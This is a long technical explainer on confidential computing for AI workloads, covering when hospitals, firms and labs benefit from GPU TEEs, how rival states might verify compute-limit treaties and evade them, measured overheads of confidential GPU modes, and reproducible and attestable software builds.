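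The hospitals should use a TEE. If they only wanted an average or another simple statistic, they should use multi-party computation instead, because it can handle that without a trusted chip. If all three trusted one hospital and the law let them send their records there, they should use an ordinary server at that hospital, which would be simpler.

### A firm renting GPUs for a private model

A firm has trained a model on its trade secrets and wants to run it for its staff on rented GPUs. The firm is the sole owner of the secrets and doesn't fully trust the cloud company's administrators. The cloud company itself poses little threat, and its contract already forbids it to look at the firm's data. A TEE adds protection against an attacker who hacks an administrator's account, whom a contract can't deter.

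The firm can probably find a trusted execution environment easily. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists products from AMD, Intel, IBM and Arm and services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The guide also repeats a vendor's claim that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access, which the memory-bus attacks have disproved.

If the model fits on one server with eight GPUs or fewer, the firm should turn on confidential mode. In that mode, a job that spans many servers loses the fast direct links between them, so a contract with the cloud company may be the better choice. If the cloud company competes with the firm, or answers to a government that wants the model, the firm should buy its own machines. If the model is public and the prompts aren't sensitive, the firm doesn't need a TEE.

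### A laboratory using its own guarded data centre

An AI laboratory that keeps its weights in a building it owns and guards is both model owner and operator, so the procedure stops at question 2 and the answer is no. Guards, access controls and a short list of people who can reach the weights should come first.

The answer assumes the laboratory is one party. A laboratory with hundreds of administrators may reasonably distrust some of them, and a TEE would prevent those with only software access from accessing the weights. This works only if other people approve the software and control the release of keys. Otherwise, the same administrators could load a program that copies the weights out.

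A TEE is also worth having when outsiders need to keep data secret from the laboratory, even though the laboratory can open its own servers. For example, users may want to hide their prompts, or an auditor may bring test questions that the laboratory must not see in advance.

### Rival states verifying an agreement on AI

Suppose two rival states agree to cap the computation used to train any one model. Each wants to inspect the other's data centres without revealing its own models.

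No such agreement is in force between the United States and China, but the two have started talking. Berkowitz reported in September that the dialogue would meet by November (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two presidents have since agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

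Almost every step of the procedure gives an unfavorable result in this case. One state's models must undergo the other state's tests. The inspected state owns the building, can open any server and may have power over a chip maker on its territory. Military secrets last for decades, the workloads are too large for cryptography, and no court can enforce the contract. Each state already has its own hardware, which the other wants to inspect.

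*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says TEEs still need research before states could use them this way. The main limitation it gives, that GPU TEEs cannot span several GPUs, is out of date. A more basic problem is that a TEE's attestation covers only that TEE.

### Why one valid report does not account for the chip

Gloria Z splits verification into three tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a state's declarations of its computing work are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, and that the declarations are complete. A TEE can help with the first two, but it provides little evidence that the declarations are complete.

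An inspector may receive a valid report showing that a confidential VM runs an approved model, but the hypervisor can start a second VM on the same machine with a different program. Neither VM can observe the other because of the isolation that protects their data, and the report would be the same whether the machine ran one VM or ten. An operator could also attach a GPU to the approved VM for the inspection, then reset it and give it to another VM. Valid reports from every GPU in the building would therefore show only what the GPUs were doing during the check.

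A small gap can be enough. In June 2026, as part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, Gloria Z estimated what an operator could do with 1% of a data centre. If the site has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, then

- 1% of the site is 100 GPUs, which together perform 10¹⁷ operations per second;
- 10²⁴ operations take 10²⁴ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or 115.7 days.

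She rounds this to about 100 days. MIRI has proposed a treaty that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, so an operator could reach the limit in under four months while correctly declaring 99% of the site's work. This assumes the GPUs run continuously at full speed. At 40% of that speed, they would need 289 days.

The result depends heavily on the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposed agreements whose limits differ by a factor of a thousand. The times below are for the same 100 GPUs.

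| Limit, in operations | Proposed rule | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI: monitoring starts | 28 hours |
| 10²³ | MIRI: ban on further training of an existing model | 11.6 days |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI: ban on training | 115.7 days |
| 10²⁵ | Another proposal: ban on training | 3.2 years |
| 10²⁷ | Two other proposals: ban on training | 317 years |

As a remedy, Baker and colleagues suggest having the chip's firmware sign a certificate for every job, so that missing hours would show up as gaps. The inspector would need to know that the firmware was never switched off or replaced, perhaps through a hardware counter that records each change or through challenges at random times. The whole scheme relies on a chip held by the state under inspection.

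### Counting computation from outside the chip

An inspector could instead measure the electricity a data centre uses, since every operation consumes energy. The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, work out the most hidden computation that a power reading cannot rule out. In simplified notation, their energy limit is

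hidden operations ≤ [(h − l) × D + s] / c

Here D is the number of declared operations, h and l are the highest and lowest energy that each might legitimately use, s is the uncertainty about cooling and other overheads, and c is the lowest energy a hidden operation can use. Suppose an operator declares 100 operations that might take 6 to 10 joules each. The inspector must accept a reading of up to 1,000 joules. If the operator does the declared work with only 600 joules, the remaining 400 are enough for 80 hidden operations at 5 joules each. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

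Using measurements on NVIDIA's A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that the upper limit on hidden work was 1.16 times what the machine can do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. In practice, a deliberately deceptive schedule hid at least 0.41 times the machine's capacity. When the inspector could impose strict conditions, such as rerunning the declared work at the same settings, the upper limit fell to 5.9%. At the site with 10,000 GPUs, that would still be enough to reach 10²⁴ operations in less than 20 days.

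Meters are better for identifying the kind of work than for measuring how much was done. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current flowing into a GPU for 23.4 hours and built a detector from examples of idling and inference. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, even with five kinds of disguise. The detector depends on complete and honest recordings of the permitted work, and a state might try to corrupt those recordings.

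*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested training hidden in declared inference. The best disguise went undetected for a day in about one in seven runs, but it took 93% more computation to reach the same result. That would extend the 115.7-day run to about 223 days, with a risk of discovery each day. A company would probably give up given that delay and risk, but a state that wanted the model badly enough might not.

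Another option is to monitor the cables that carry data into and out of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that hashes all of this data. The inspector receives only the hashes and later picks some at random. The operator must then produce the matching data and show, in a separate guarded facility, that the declared work generates it. Passive optical splitters let each side check the signals, so the two sides don't need a processor they both trust.

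If an operator misreports a fraction p of its records, k random checks catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With 3,200 checks, an inspector has a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in a thousand. The device is meant to stop the results of secret training from leaving the building by cable. It does not prevent the training itself, and guards would have to stop anyone from carrying the results out.

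None of these methods covers an undeclared site. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100 GPUs, by their cooling equipment. A site with 100 of these GPUs fits in a 12-metre container and looks like any other air-conditioned building. Those 100 GPUs are roughly the hidden 1% in Gloria Z's example, so a state could cheat using a container without tampering with its declared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million AI chips may have no traceable owner.

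They describe a cruder fallback that works for declared sites, in which inspectors switch off any hardware they cannot verify and keep checking that it stays off. New chips are also relatively easy to track because few factories can make them.

### The case for purpose-built hardware

Some researchers want to build chips that could report how much computation a training run used without exposing the model. O'Gara and colleagues, who report on a 2024 workshop of hardware, AI and policy researchers, argue that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because chips can't be copied. A few companies make nearly all advanced chips. In 2023, high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced, so rules for them could avoid affecting ordinary computers.

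IFP, a US think tank, proposes adding a separate "guarantee processor" to each AI chip. It would sit on the chip's data path and check claims about the chip's work, inside an enclosure that wipes its secrets and disables the chip if someone breaks in. IFP compares the idea to the odometer, which let used-car sellers prove how far a car had travelled. It estimates that a three-year public programme costing about $30 million could develop the design enough for industry to take over. IFP considers cryptography alone far too computationally demanding, and it still is for proving a large training run.

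These proposals address weaknesses of today's TEEs. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that engineers designed existing components to resist other attackers, whereas here the attacker may be the chip's owner. They also warn against delay, because every year adds more chips without such features. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

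### Who can inspect the chip, and who holds its keys

Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest obstacle. A hidden back door would make every report from a chip worthless. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for security components, and some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. Even with a published design, inspectors must still confirm that the factory followed it and that the chip uses the open component rather than containing it as a decoy.

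Baker and colleagues describe a check in which inspectors take a random sample of chips, strip them layer by layer, scan each layer with an electron microscope and compare the result with the design. By the same sampling formula, if a state has doctored 1% of its GPUs, examining 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Destroying 300 GPUs would cost about $9 million at the same price, which is affordable for a treaty. Recognising a subtle change in the layers is harder, and a survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues concludes that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

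Instead of publishing their designs, chip makers could be required by law to show them to outside experts who promise confidentiality, but rival states would each want their own experts to take part.

Even if the chip is flawless, neither state will trust a company in the other's territory with the maker's certifying keys. The states could revoke those keys and install jointly controlled ones, or require signatures from several parties. O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that instead derives its key from tiny manufacturing irregularities in its enclosure. Opening the enclosure changes the irregularities and destroys the key. The maker would not need to install a key, but someone trusted would still have to record which keys belong to genuine chips.

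### Hardware that serves its maker

Some critics reject TEEs altogether. They argue that companies have used TEEs and locked start-up software against device owners, to enforce copy protection and block software the maker has not approved. O'Gara and colleagues support this with the example of Intel On Demand, which makes customers buy licences to unlock functions of a chip. They suggest that chip companies could also use monitoring to keep cheaper gaming GPUs out of AI data centres. They recall the Clipper chip too, a 1990s US government project with a built-in back door for reading private communications, which failed amid widespread criticism. Critics expect any new monitoring system to turn into surveillance over time, whatever its designers intend.

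Many of these critics would probably be satisfied if the owner of a personal computer held the keys and decided what could run. That can't work for a treaty, because the owner is the party under inspection. The alternatives that fit their objection are outside the chip, which would still run whatever its owner chose: human inspectors, power meters, network taps with published designs, and protection for whistleblowers. People who fear surveillance would also want the law to limit the checks to very large data centres, as O'Gara and colleagues recommend.

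### The verdict for rival states

Rival states should not rely on today's TEEs as their main evidence. Baker and colleagues recommend several independent layers, and consider whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work the most ready to use. They expect that states could get around the technical layers until research has advanced much further. A TEE could still be useful in a small cluster that both sides guard, where inspectors rerun a sample of the declared work. An attacker there would have to get past the other side's guards to reach a memory module.

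Chips with open designs, sampled by both sides and carrying jointly controlled keys, would make TEEs much more useful for declared sites, and so would a higher limit. With a limit of 10²⁷ operations, a hidden 1% of the example site is harmless, although 1% of a site with a million GPUs would reach that limit in about three years. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a treaty would have to lower its limit over time, because better algorithms reduce the computation that a dangerous model needs.

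## Measuring and reducing the slowdown

Once the firm decides to rent confidential GPUs for its private model, it has to work out how many it needs. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, a well-tuned service loses about 1 to 3% of its throughput, measured in tokens per second. With default software settings, the loss can be 30 to 40%. Most of the difference depends on how often the software makes the CPU and the GPU wait for each other.

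### Where the time goes

Confidential mode barely slows computation inside the GPU, where the data is in plaintext. The slowdown occurs when data or commands enter or leave the GPU. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured this on a B300, and Asad and Grunseid measured it on B200s.

| Operation | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying large matrices | 1,574 trillion operations/s | 1,570 trillion operations/s | Yin and Wang |
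| Copying data from CPU to GPU | 55.5 GB/s | 11.3 GB/s | Yin and Wang |
| Sending one command to the GPU | 3.45 µs | 15.7 µs | Asad and Grunseid |
| Small write from one GPU to another | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | Asad and Grunseid |

Copies are slow because the CPU encrypts them in software, using only about one core per GPU at a time. This matters most at start-up, when the model's weights are copied to the GPU, where they stay. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 59 GiB model with the default loader of vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. At 11.3 GB/s the copying alone would take about six seconds, so most of the delay came from how the loader prepared and divided the data. Yin and Wang cut the time to 8.4 seconds by opening eight parallel sessions with the GPU in advance. Attestation also adds to start-up time, but Schambach and colleagues measured it at only 1.2 seconds.

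A service sends commands to the GPU for as long as it runs. Each command starts a small program called a kernel, and confidential mode adds roughly 12 microseconds to the command, however short the kernel is.

Traffic between GPUs loses 11 to 18% of its bandwidth on the B200, and small messages take about four times as long. Asad and Grunseid attribute this to NVLink encryption. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports a similar delay of roughly 10 microseconds per exchange on the H200, which doesn't encrypt NVLink. Verma and Drean suspect the GPU's firmware, so encryption is probably only part of the cause on the B200.

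### A worked example with 181 commands

Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that imitates a language model generating one token for each of eight requests. Each step runs five matrix multiplications in each of 36 layers, plus a final one, for a total of 181 commands. A step took 2,644 microseconds with confidential mode off and 6,358 with it on, a ratio they give as 2.41.

The simplest explanation is the extra cost per command:

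- predicted extra time: 181 × 12 = 2,172 µs
- measured extra time: 6,358 − 2,644 = 3,714 µs
- left over: 3,714 − 2,172 = 1,542 µs

The product accounts for 58% of the slowdown. Each command would have to take an extra 20.5 microseconds to account for all of it. That is possible, since Asad and Grunseid treat 12 microseconds as a minimum and measured about 31 microseconds per command in a VM with eight GPUs. But this test used one GPU, and their figures don't show what caused the rest of the slowdown.

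CUDA graphs still reduce the slowdown. A CUDA graph records a sequence of commands that the GPU can replay when it receives a single command. With the whole step in one graph, the step took 2,500 microseconds with confidential mode off and 2,589 with it on, a ratio of 1.04.

In practice, serving programs rarely capture the whole step. vLLM splits its graph at every attention layer, which leaves about 185 commands per step. When Asad and Grunseid ran a nine-billion-parameter model this way with eight requests, confidential mode lengthened each step from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. An extra 12 microseconds for each of the 185 commands adds up to 2.22 milliseconds, which explains nearly all of the 2.28-millisecond increase.

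### Copies that hold up the next step

With more requests, small copies from the CPU to the GPU also become an important source of delay. Yin and Wang ran vLLM with 128 simultaneous requests on a B300 and found that confidential mode added 8.7 milliseconds per step. At 12 microseconds each, 185 commands would account for only a quarter of that. Using a profiler, they traced almost the whole slowdown to the small copies, each of which took 1,389 microseconds instead of 32.

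Encrypting a few bytes can't take that long, so the delay more likely comes from waiting. Serving programs normally start a copy and do other work while it finishes, but in confidential mode the copy blocks the program that requested it. If that program also schedules the GPU's next step, the GPU sits idle.

Asad and Grunseid saw the same problem in SGLang, another serving program, when it copied each finished token back to the CPU. The standard version lost 34 to 39% of its throughput running Qwen3-8B on one B200. NVIDIA's patches move the copy to a separate thread so the scheduler can continue. With the patches and full graphs, a larger model on one GPU typically lost about 1% or less of its throughput, though the loss was 6.5% for one combination of prompt and answer lengths.

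vLLM users can get part of this benefit by switching off its "async scheduling" option. In Yin and Wang's test, that raised confidential throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. They put the remaining cost of confidentiality at about 1%, because they compare it with an unprotected server that has the option off too. A customer would compare it with the fastest unprotected setting, 4,522 tokens per second, and would still be 9% short.

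A standard called TDISP would let the GPU reach the VM's private memory directly, which should remove much of this slowdown. The systems in these tests didn't support it yet.

### Why published figures range from 1% to almost half

The table converts the main results to the share of unprotected throughput that each service lost.

| Source | Hardware and software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One to eight B200s, tuned | About 1–3% |
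| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard SGLang | 34–39% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server, patched SGLang | 1.0–7.5% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s, standard vLLM | 30–48% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | One H100 | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | One H100, vLLM | 4–8% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, early-2025 software | Probably 26–39% |

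Some of the disagreement comes from how the slowdown is calculated. Wang and colleagues report throughput drops of 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but they divide the difference by the confidential speed. Mistral-7B fell from 1,458.65 to 1,239.26 tokens per second, a drop of 15.0% from the original speed. Schambach and colleagues' range of 35 to 63% appears to use the same formula, because the time per token rose by similar percentages.

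Software accounts for much more. The lowest Blackwell figures come from patched programs, and the highest from standard ones. The workload also matters. Schambach and colleagues used prompts and answers of only 128 tokens, so the fixed overhead was spread over little GPU work, and the slowdown shrank as they processed more requests together.

Faster GPUs can also increase the percentage slowdown. Yin and Wang's vLLM setup lost about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300, because calculation sped up but copying did not. The comparison is rough because the B300 needed a newer version of vLLM. None of this fully explains why two studies of a single H100 found slowdowns of 4 to 8% and 15 to 17.5%. The studies used different processors, models and cloud providers, and Wang and colleagues did not measure which operations took the extra time.

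Asad and Grunseid ran the best-controlled comparison, using the same machine and disks for each pair of tests and changing only the confidential settings. However, they work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing vendor, and the other Blackwell figures also come from companies with products to sell. NVIDIA's similar results on another model make the low figures more believable, but a buyer should treat 1 to 3% as a target to test for. Single runs in the B200 study varied by about two percentage points, which is as large as the effect itself, although the main measurements were repeated five times.

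### Training loses more

During training, GPUs exchange large amounts of data at every step. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode lengthened a training step by 13% for a 41-billion-parameter model and by 11% for a mixture-of-experts model of similar size. Their headline range of 10 to 13% leaves out a run with 8-bit numbers, which confidential mode slowed by 24%. The 8-bit format speeds up calculation but not the exchange of data, so they recommend 16-bit numbers for confidential training.

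Verma and Drean measured larger losses when they fine-tuned existing models on eight H200s or B300s. Updating all the weights reduced throughput by 18 to 21%. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, reduced it by 30 to 32%, because it involves less calculation but much of the same coordination.

These results are far better than earlier ones. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) reported that training on four protected GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average as training without protection. It still took 3.03 times as long after the exchanges between GPUs were grouped into fewer, larger ones.

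### Settings to choose and symptoms to look for

For inference, these choices affect the loss most:

- Graph capture: the firm should record as much of each step as its software allows. Verma and Drean found that running vLLM without graphs added 25 to 35 percentage points to the overhead.
- Batch size: processing more requests together spreads out the fixed costs. On eight B300s with standard vLLM, the loss fell from 48% with one short request to 30% with 32 long ones. In a tuned service the loss may rise instead, because the GPUs exchange more data. Asad and Grunseid saw it go from nothing at eight requests to 5.4% at 64, but total throughput more than quadrupled, so large batches were still worthwhile.
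- Type of parallelism: tensor parallelism splits each layer across GPUs, which then have to combine their results. Splitting one model across four B200s instead of eight halved the loss, from about 3% to 1.5%, and kept 94% of the throughput. Placing different experts on different GPUs, or giving each GPU its own requests, can reduce this traffic further.
- Output length: reading a prompt requires a large exchange between GPUs, while each new token requires a small one. With 1,024-token prompts on eight B200s, the loss was 14.4% for 256-token answers and about 3% for 2,048-token answers. A service that returns short verdicts should budget for the higher figure.
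- Speculative decoding: this technique guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them, which adds trips between CPU and GPU. It raised the overhead on one Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%, so it may no longer save time.

GPU utilisation and power draw help to diagnose a bad configuration. When standard SGLang lost 39% of its throughput, the GPU was waiting for the CPU, so its utilisation fell from 74% to 57% and its power draw from 687 to 543 watts. If traffic between GPUs is the bottleneck, utilisation tends to rise instead. Utilisation of 100% with high power draw and low throughput can mean that an earlier test left the GPU in a bad state. Asad and Grunseid once measured a 16% loss for this reason, which fell to 2% after a reboot.

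The exact cause of a slowdown is harder to find in confidential mode because NVIDIA disables GPU profiling and fine-grained timers, which could both leak information about protected data. The timers can return negative durations, so programs that time several versions of a kernel may not pick the fastest. NVIDIA's patches time the kernels with a different clock. Engineers can still profile the CPU side and measure total throughput. Blackwell's confidential mode also disables multicast, which lets the switches between GPUs combine results, so kernels that depend on it need a replacement.

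### When a CPU is enough

A firm with a small model may not need a GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference*, a study from ETH Zurich with some Intel support, ran Llama 2 models on Intel processors and found throughput losses below 10% for both SGX and TDX. Part of TDX's loss came from the virtual machine itself, which a cloud customer would normally use anyway.

For the seven-billion-parameter version, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a TDX server when handling few requests at once. The costs were about equal at 128 simultaneous requests, and longer prompts also favoured the GPU. The CPU figures are for a single processor. When the model ran across two, the overhead was 12 to 24% for TDX and reached 230% for SGX, which could not place data in the memory nearest to the processor using it.

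### Extra GPUs for a fleet of 100

Suppose the firm now needs 100 ordinary H100s and its model behaves like Qwen3-30B-A3B in Wang and colleagues' test. Throughput per GPU would fall from 993.80 to 820.31 tokens per second, so the firm would need

100 × 993.80 / 820.31 = 121.1

or 122 GPUs, 22 more than before. Adding 17.5%, the share of throughput lost, would give only 118 and leave the service short. For comparison, a tuned B200 service with a 3% loss would need four extra GPUs per hundred, and one with the 38.9% loss of standard SGLang would need 64.

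A confidential server can reach its limit at a lower load than an ordinary one, so average throughput is not enough for planning. In Wang and colleagues' test, the confidential server's throughput stopped rising at 32 simultaneous requests, while the ordinary server's rose until about 40. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds on the confidential server and 2.9 seconds on the ordinary one. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25% more capacity as a starting point, but 15% would not have been enough for either model they tested. The firm should test its own model at peak load before it signs a contract for the GPUs.

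## Building a software environment that others can reproduce

After budgeting for the GPUs, the model company can build the software that will run on them. The hospital will check that software by its measurement, but it can't interpret the measurement until someone links it to source code. Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior", because a genuine chip will sign a valid report even for a software image that contains a back door.

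Without that link, the hospital has to trust the company's claim about what the image contains, and even an honest company can be wrong. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins et al., 2025) describes how attackers broke into SolarWinds' build server in 2020 and added code to its software updates. The added code was not in the source repository, so a review of the repository would not have found it.

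### From source code to an expected measurement

1. The company pins its source and tools. It picks one exact snapshot of the code and lists every library and compiler by version and hash.
2. It builds the software deterministically, so that the same inputs always give the same bytes.
3. It hashes the resulting disk image.
4. From the image, the firmware and the start-up settings, it calculates the expected measurement, which is the value a chip should report after loading exactly these things.
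5. It publishes that value in a transparency log, next to the source snapshot.
6. The hospital, or a reviewer it trusts, repeats steps 2 to 4 and compares the result with both the log and the hardware's report.

The result is usually a list of acceptable values, because each software release and each type of processor gives a different one.

Some cloud providers make the fourth step impossible. *SoK: A Cloudy View on Trust Relationships of CVMs* (Eisoldt, Galanou and colleagues, 2025) found that AWS altered customers' SEV-SNP images with a closed-source tool before launch and did not let customers export the altered version. Customers therefore could not reproduce the operating system's measurement and had to trust AWS for that part. Before choosing a provider, customers can ask whether it will run an image unmodified and publish the firmware it uses.

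### Why two builds of the same code differ

Build tools record details of the machine they run on, so two builds of the same code often give different files.

| Cause | How it changes the output | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps, user names and machine names | The build writes them into the program | Set them to fixed values |
| File order | An archive stores files in whatever order the disk lists them | Sort the files first |
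| Folder paths | The program records where its source code was | Build in the same folder everywhere |
| Unpinned packages | The package manager fetches a newer version | List every package by version and hash |
| Signatures made during the build | Each build uses a new key or a new random number | Sign afterwards, where possible |
| Closed drivers | Outsiders have no source to rebuild | Pin the vendor's file by hash and trust the vendor |

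Closed drivers affect AI because much of NVIDIA's GPU software is not open source. A company can still build an identical image that includes NVIDIA's files, but nobody outside NVIDIA can trace those files to source code.

*Bitwise-Reproducible Kernel Builds for the WhatsApp TEE* (Lilly, 2026) describes a practical way to find the other causes. Lilly, an engineer at Meta, built the Linux kernel twice, hashed each of its roughly 4,800 compiled pieces and compared the two lists. Lilly traced each mismatch to a cause, then fixed and rebuilt until the two kernels were identical. The test used the public version of Linux, without the changes Meta makes for its own servers. Lilly removed some differences by switching off features, including kernel module signing, which helps keep out unapproved drivers. A production system would need to replace that protection.

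A single library that varies between builds can make the whole image impossible to reproduce. According to Hugenroth and colleagues, the Debian project, which maintains a widely used version of Linux, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. The share of its packages that could not be reproduced fell from 6.1% in the 2017 release to 2.0% in the 2023 release. Tools such as Nix make it much easier to recreate a build environment on another machine, but *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) points out that an identical environment can still produce different output if the compiler behaves unpredictably.

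*Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) notes that anyone who checks a build by repeating it needs the full set of build tools and about as much computing power as the original builder. It explores zero-knowledge proofs of compilation as an alternative. Muto and Suzaki (2026), in *Attestable Build Chain*, object that matching outputs do not show how the original build ran. This gap is minor for the hospital, because identical bytes from reviewed source are enough for its purposes, unless both builders used a compromised compiler that put the same back door into both copies.

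### Building inside a TEE

When a build cannot be made deterministic, the company can run it inside a TEE and have the hardware sign a record of what went in and what came out. Hugenroth and colleagues call this an attestable build. Theirs works as follows:

1. A fresh enclave starts from a public image. A small observer program inside it opens a sandbox, a closed-off area for running untrusted code.
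2. The sandbox downloads the source code and build instructions and passes their hash to the observer, which accepts such a hash only once.
3. The project's own build scripts run in the sandbox. They could contain anything, so from this point the observer treats the sandbox as hostile.
4. The sandbox passes on the hash of the finished program.
5. The hardware signs a statement containing the enclave's measurement, the source hash and the program hash, which the developer publishes with the program.

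If a malicious script gives a false hash in the fourth step, users will find that it doesn't match the program they receive. The script could do more harm by changing the source hash, so the observer stores that hash outside the sandbox before any script runs.

The researchers tested the system on eleven projects, including the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and five Debian packages that were still not reproducible. Building everything took 1 hour 22 minutes on an ordinary host and 1 hour 34 minutes in enclaves, or 14% longer. With a stricter sandbox that intercepts every request to the operating system, it took 2 hours 14 minutes, or 62% longer. Starting each enclave added about 42 seconds. Some small projects built faster in enclaves, probably because an enclave keeps all its files in memory.

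This convenience requires users to trust the hardware. Hugenroth and colleagues argue that a build needs less from a TEE than private computation does, since the source is often public and only the integrity of the build matters. An attack that only lets the host watch, such as TDXRay, would do no harm. But TEE.fail also started by watching memory and used what it saw to steal an attestation key. Someone with such a key could sign a build statement for a program that no TEE had built. The prototype runs on AWS Nitro Enclaves, so its users also have to trust AWS.

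Combining both methods gives a stronger guarantee. If TEEs from Intel, AMD and Arm each run the same reproducible build and get the same bytes, users are safe as long as any one of the three is sound, even if they don't know which. This works only for software that is already reproducible.

Attestable builds also need a trustworthy starting point, because someone must trace the measurement of the build enclave itself to source code. Hugenroth and colleagues recommend a reproducible build for that enclave's image but leave it to future work. Arko and Asad, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, say their build system, Kettle, provides one. But the version they describe has no inner sandbox yet, so a hostile build script has a better chance of tampering with the record.

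A company that won't publish its source can use the same method. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), a builder inside a TEE publishes the hash of the private source and the measurement of the resulting program, but the program goes only to the servers that will run it. An auditor who has read the source under a confidentiality agreement can hash it and confirm that it produced the program whose measurement the hospital sees. The builder has to be public, either as reproducible source or as a binary.

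A sensible approach for the hospital's system is to make the base image reproducible, because it changes slowly and everything else depends on it, and to use attested builds for the parts that are hard to make reproducible.

### How measured boot combines the parts

A confidential VM starts in stages. Firmware loads the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel loads the application. In measured boot, the system adds each component to a register before running it. Software can extend the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice. The rule is

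new value = hash(old value joined with next component)

In practice, the formula uses a hash of the next component, so a large file takes up no more room than a small one. For example, suppose each component has a three-digit fingerprint. A toy hash joins the digits of the old value and the fingerprint into one number and keeps the remainder after division by 97.

| Step | Approved system | One component changed | Same components, different order |
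|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First | Firmware 412 → 24 | Firmware 412 → 24 | Firmware 412 → 24 |
| Second | Kernel 305: 24305 → 55 | Kernel 306: 24306 → 56 | Application 768: 24768 → 33 |
| Third | Application 768: 55768 → **90** | Application 768: 56768 → **23** | Kernel 305: 33305 → **34** |

The changed kernel alters the final value even though the application after it is the same. Real hashes rule out hiding such a change, but with only 97 possible values, an attacker could do it easily. A fake application with the fingerprint 156 would bring the second system's final value back to 90.

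A measured component can also check the next one against a hash it contains. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes the use of this method in WhatsApp's service for running AI on private messages. The chip's measurement covers the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's start-up options and a small initial file system. The initial file system contains a hash of the main file system and uses it to check the main file system before loading it. Software in the main file system then checks the application. Arko and Asad stress that the start-up options belong in the measurement, because an option can switch off a security feature without changing the kernel.

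### Inputs that the measurement leaves out

Suppose the company's program has a setting called LOG_PROMPTS, which its engineers use to find bugs. The program reads the setting from an environment variable, a named value it receives at startup, and the host supplies the file containing these values.

| What the register covers | Logging off | Logging on |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware, kernel and application | 90 | 90 |
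| The same, plus the settings file (111 or 112) | 95 | 96 |

If the company left the settings out of the measurement, the operator can switch logging on. The program will then copy each radiologist's question into a log that the host can read, and the hospital will still see the expected value, 90. This can happen even though the chip has correctly measured everything it was given and nobody has broken any encryption.

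Auditors found a more serious case of this in WhatsApp's system. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a pre-launch report by the security company Trail of Bits, lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. One was that the confidential VMs read environment variables from a disk image that the host supplied and the measurement did not cover. An insider at Meta could have used a variable to load malicious code into the VM with full privileges, and users' phones would still have accepted the attestation.

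The ACPI tables, which describe a computer's devices to its operating system, had the same problem. The hypervisor supplies them, but the measurement did not include them, so a malicious hypervisor could have described a fake device that reads and writes the VM's memory during start-up.

Meta fixed both problems before launch. A custom bootloader now checks the ACPI tables. The system now accepts only safe characters in environment variables and rejects variables known to be dangerous, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). This filtering stops code injection, but it would not catch LOG_PROMPTS=on, which looks harmless. A safer design lists the variables and values the program will accept and ignores everything else.

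Trail of Bits' general rule is to measure every input or treat it as hostile. Measuring works for inputs that should be the same on every machine. Values that differ between machines, such as network addresses, would give each server its own measurement, so the program has to validate them instead. The auditors think Meta would have found many of the flaws if it had tested what happens when something goes wrong. A builder can do this by altering each input that the host controls, one at a time, and confirming that either the measurement changes or the VM rejects the input.

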